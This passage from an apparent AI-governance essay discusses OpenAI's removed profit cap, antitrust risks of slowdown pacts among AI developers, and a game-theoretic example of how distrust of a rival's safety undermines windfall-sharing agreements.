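OpenAI's limit on investor returns shows that such a commitment can be dropped before the windfall arrives. From 2019, investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit had a right to the profits above the cap. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap was meant to reduce the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profits. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

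The nonprofit received in return a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether this was worth as much as the rights it replaced, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of either. The coalition also worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The nonprofit's directors would have to weigh these interests, and nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website.

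The leader is less likely to break a knowledge-sharing pact during the race because it shares knowledge a little at a time and loses the laggard's cooperation if it stops. But the leader keeps the final breakthrough, and the pact doesn't protect the laggard after that.

### Competition law

Agreements between rival companies may also be illegal. Stan (September 2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

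A company probably faces less legal risk if it promises on its own to donate its profits. But in the 2021 model the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing would lead to a direct agreement with a rival. Both arrangements might need government approval.

### A share is worth little if the winner causes a disaster

A company that expects its rival to cause a catastrophe has little use for a share of the profits. Suppose the runner-up thinks the leader's system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its own has a 10 percent chance, and that overtaking the leader would stop it from releasing. Overtaking is worth 0.9 V1 to the runner-up. Coming second would be worth only 0.5 V1 even if the agreement made the two prizes equal, so equal prizes would not persuade the runner-up to hold back.

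The windfall model accounts for part of this problem by multiplying the loser's payoff by the winner's safety level, so a share in a dangerous victory is worth less than a share in a safe one. But all the firms in the model agree about how safe the winner is, whereas real developers often trust their own precautions more than their rivals'. Both states in Stafford and Trager's model also know and agree on the chance of an accident.

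Evidence about the leader's safety can therefore be worth more to the runner-up than a larger share. In the example above, if an audit convinced the runner-up that the leader's risk was also 10 percent, coming second with a β of 0.8 would be worth 0.72 of V1, up from 0.4. OpenAI's pledge similarly applies only to a leader that OpenAI considers safety-conscious. A company that joined the leading project might also gain some influence over its precautions.
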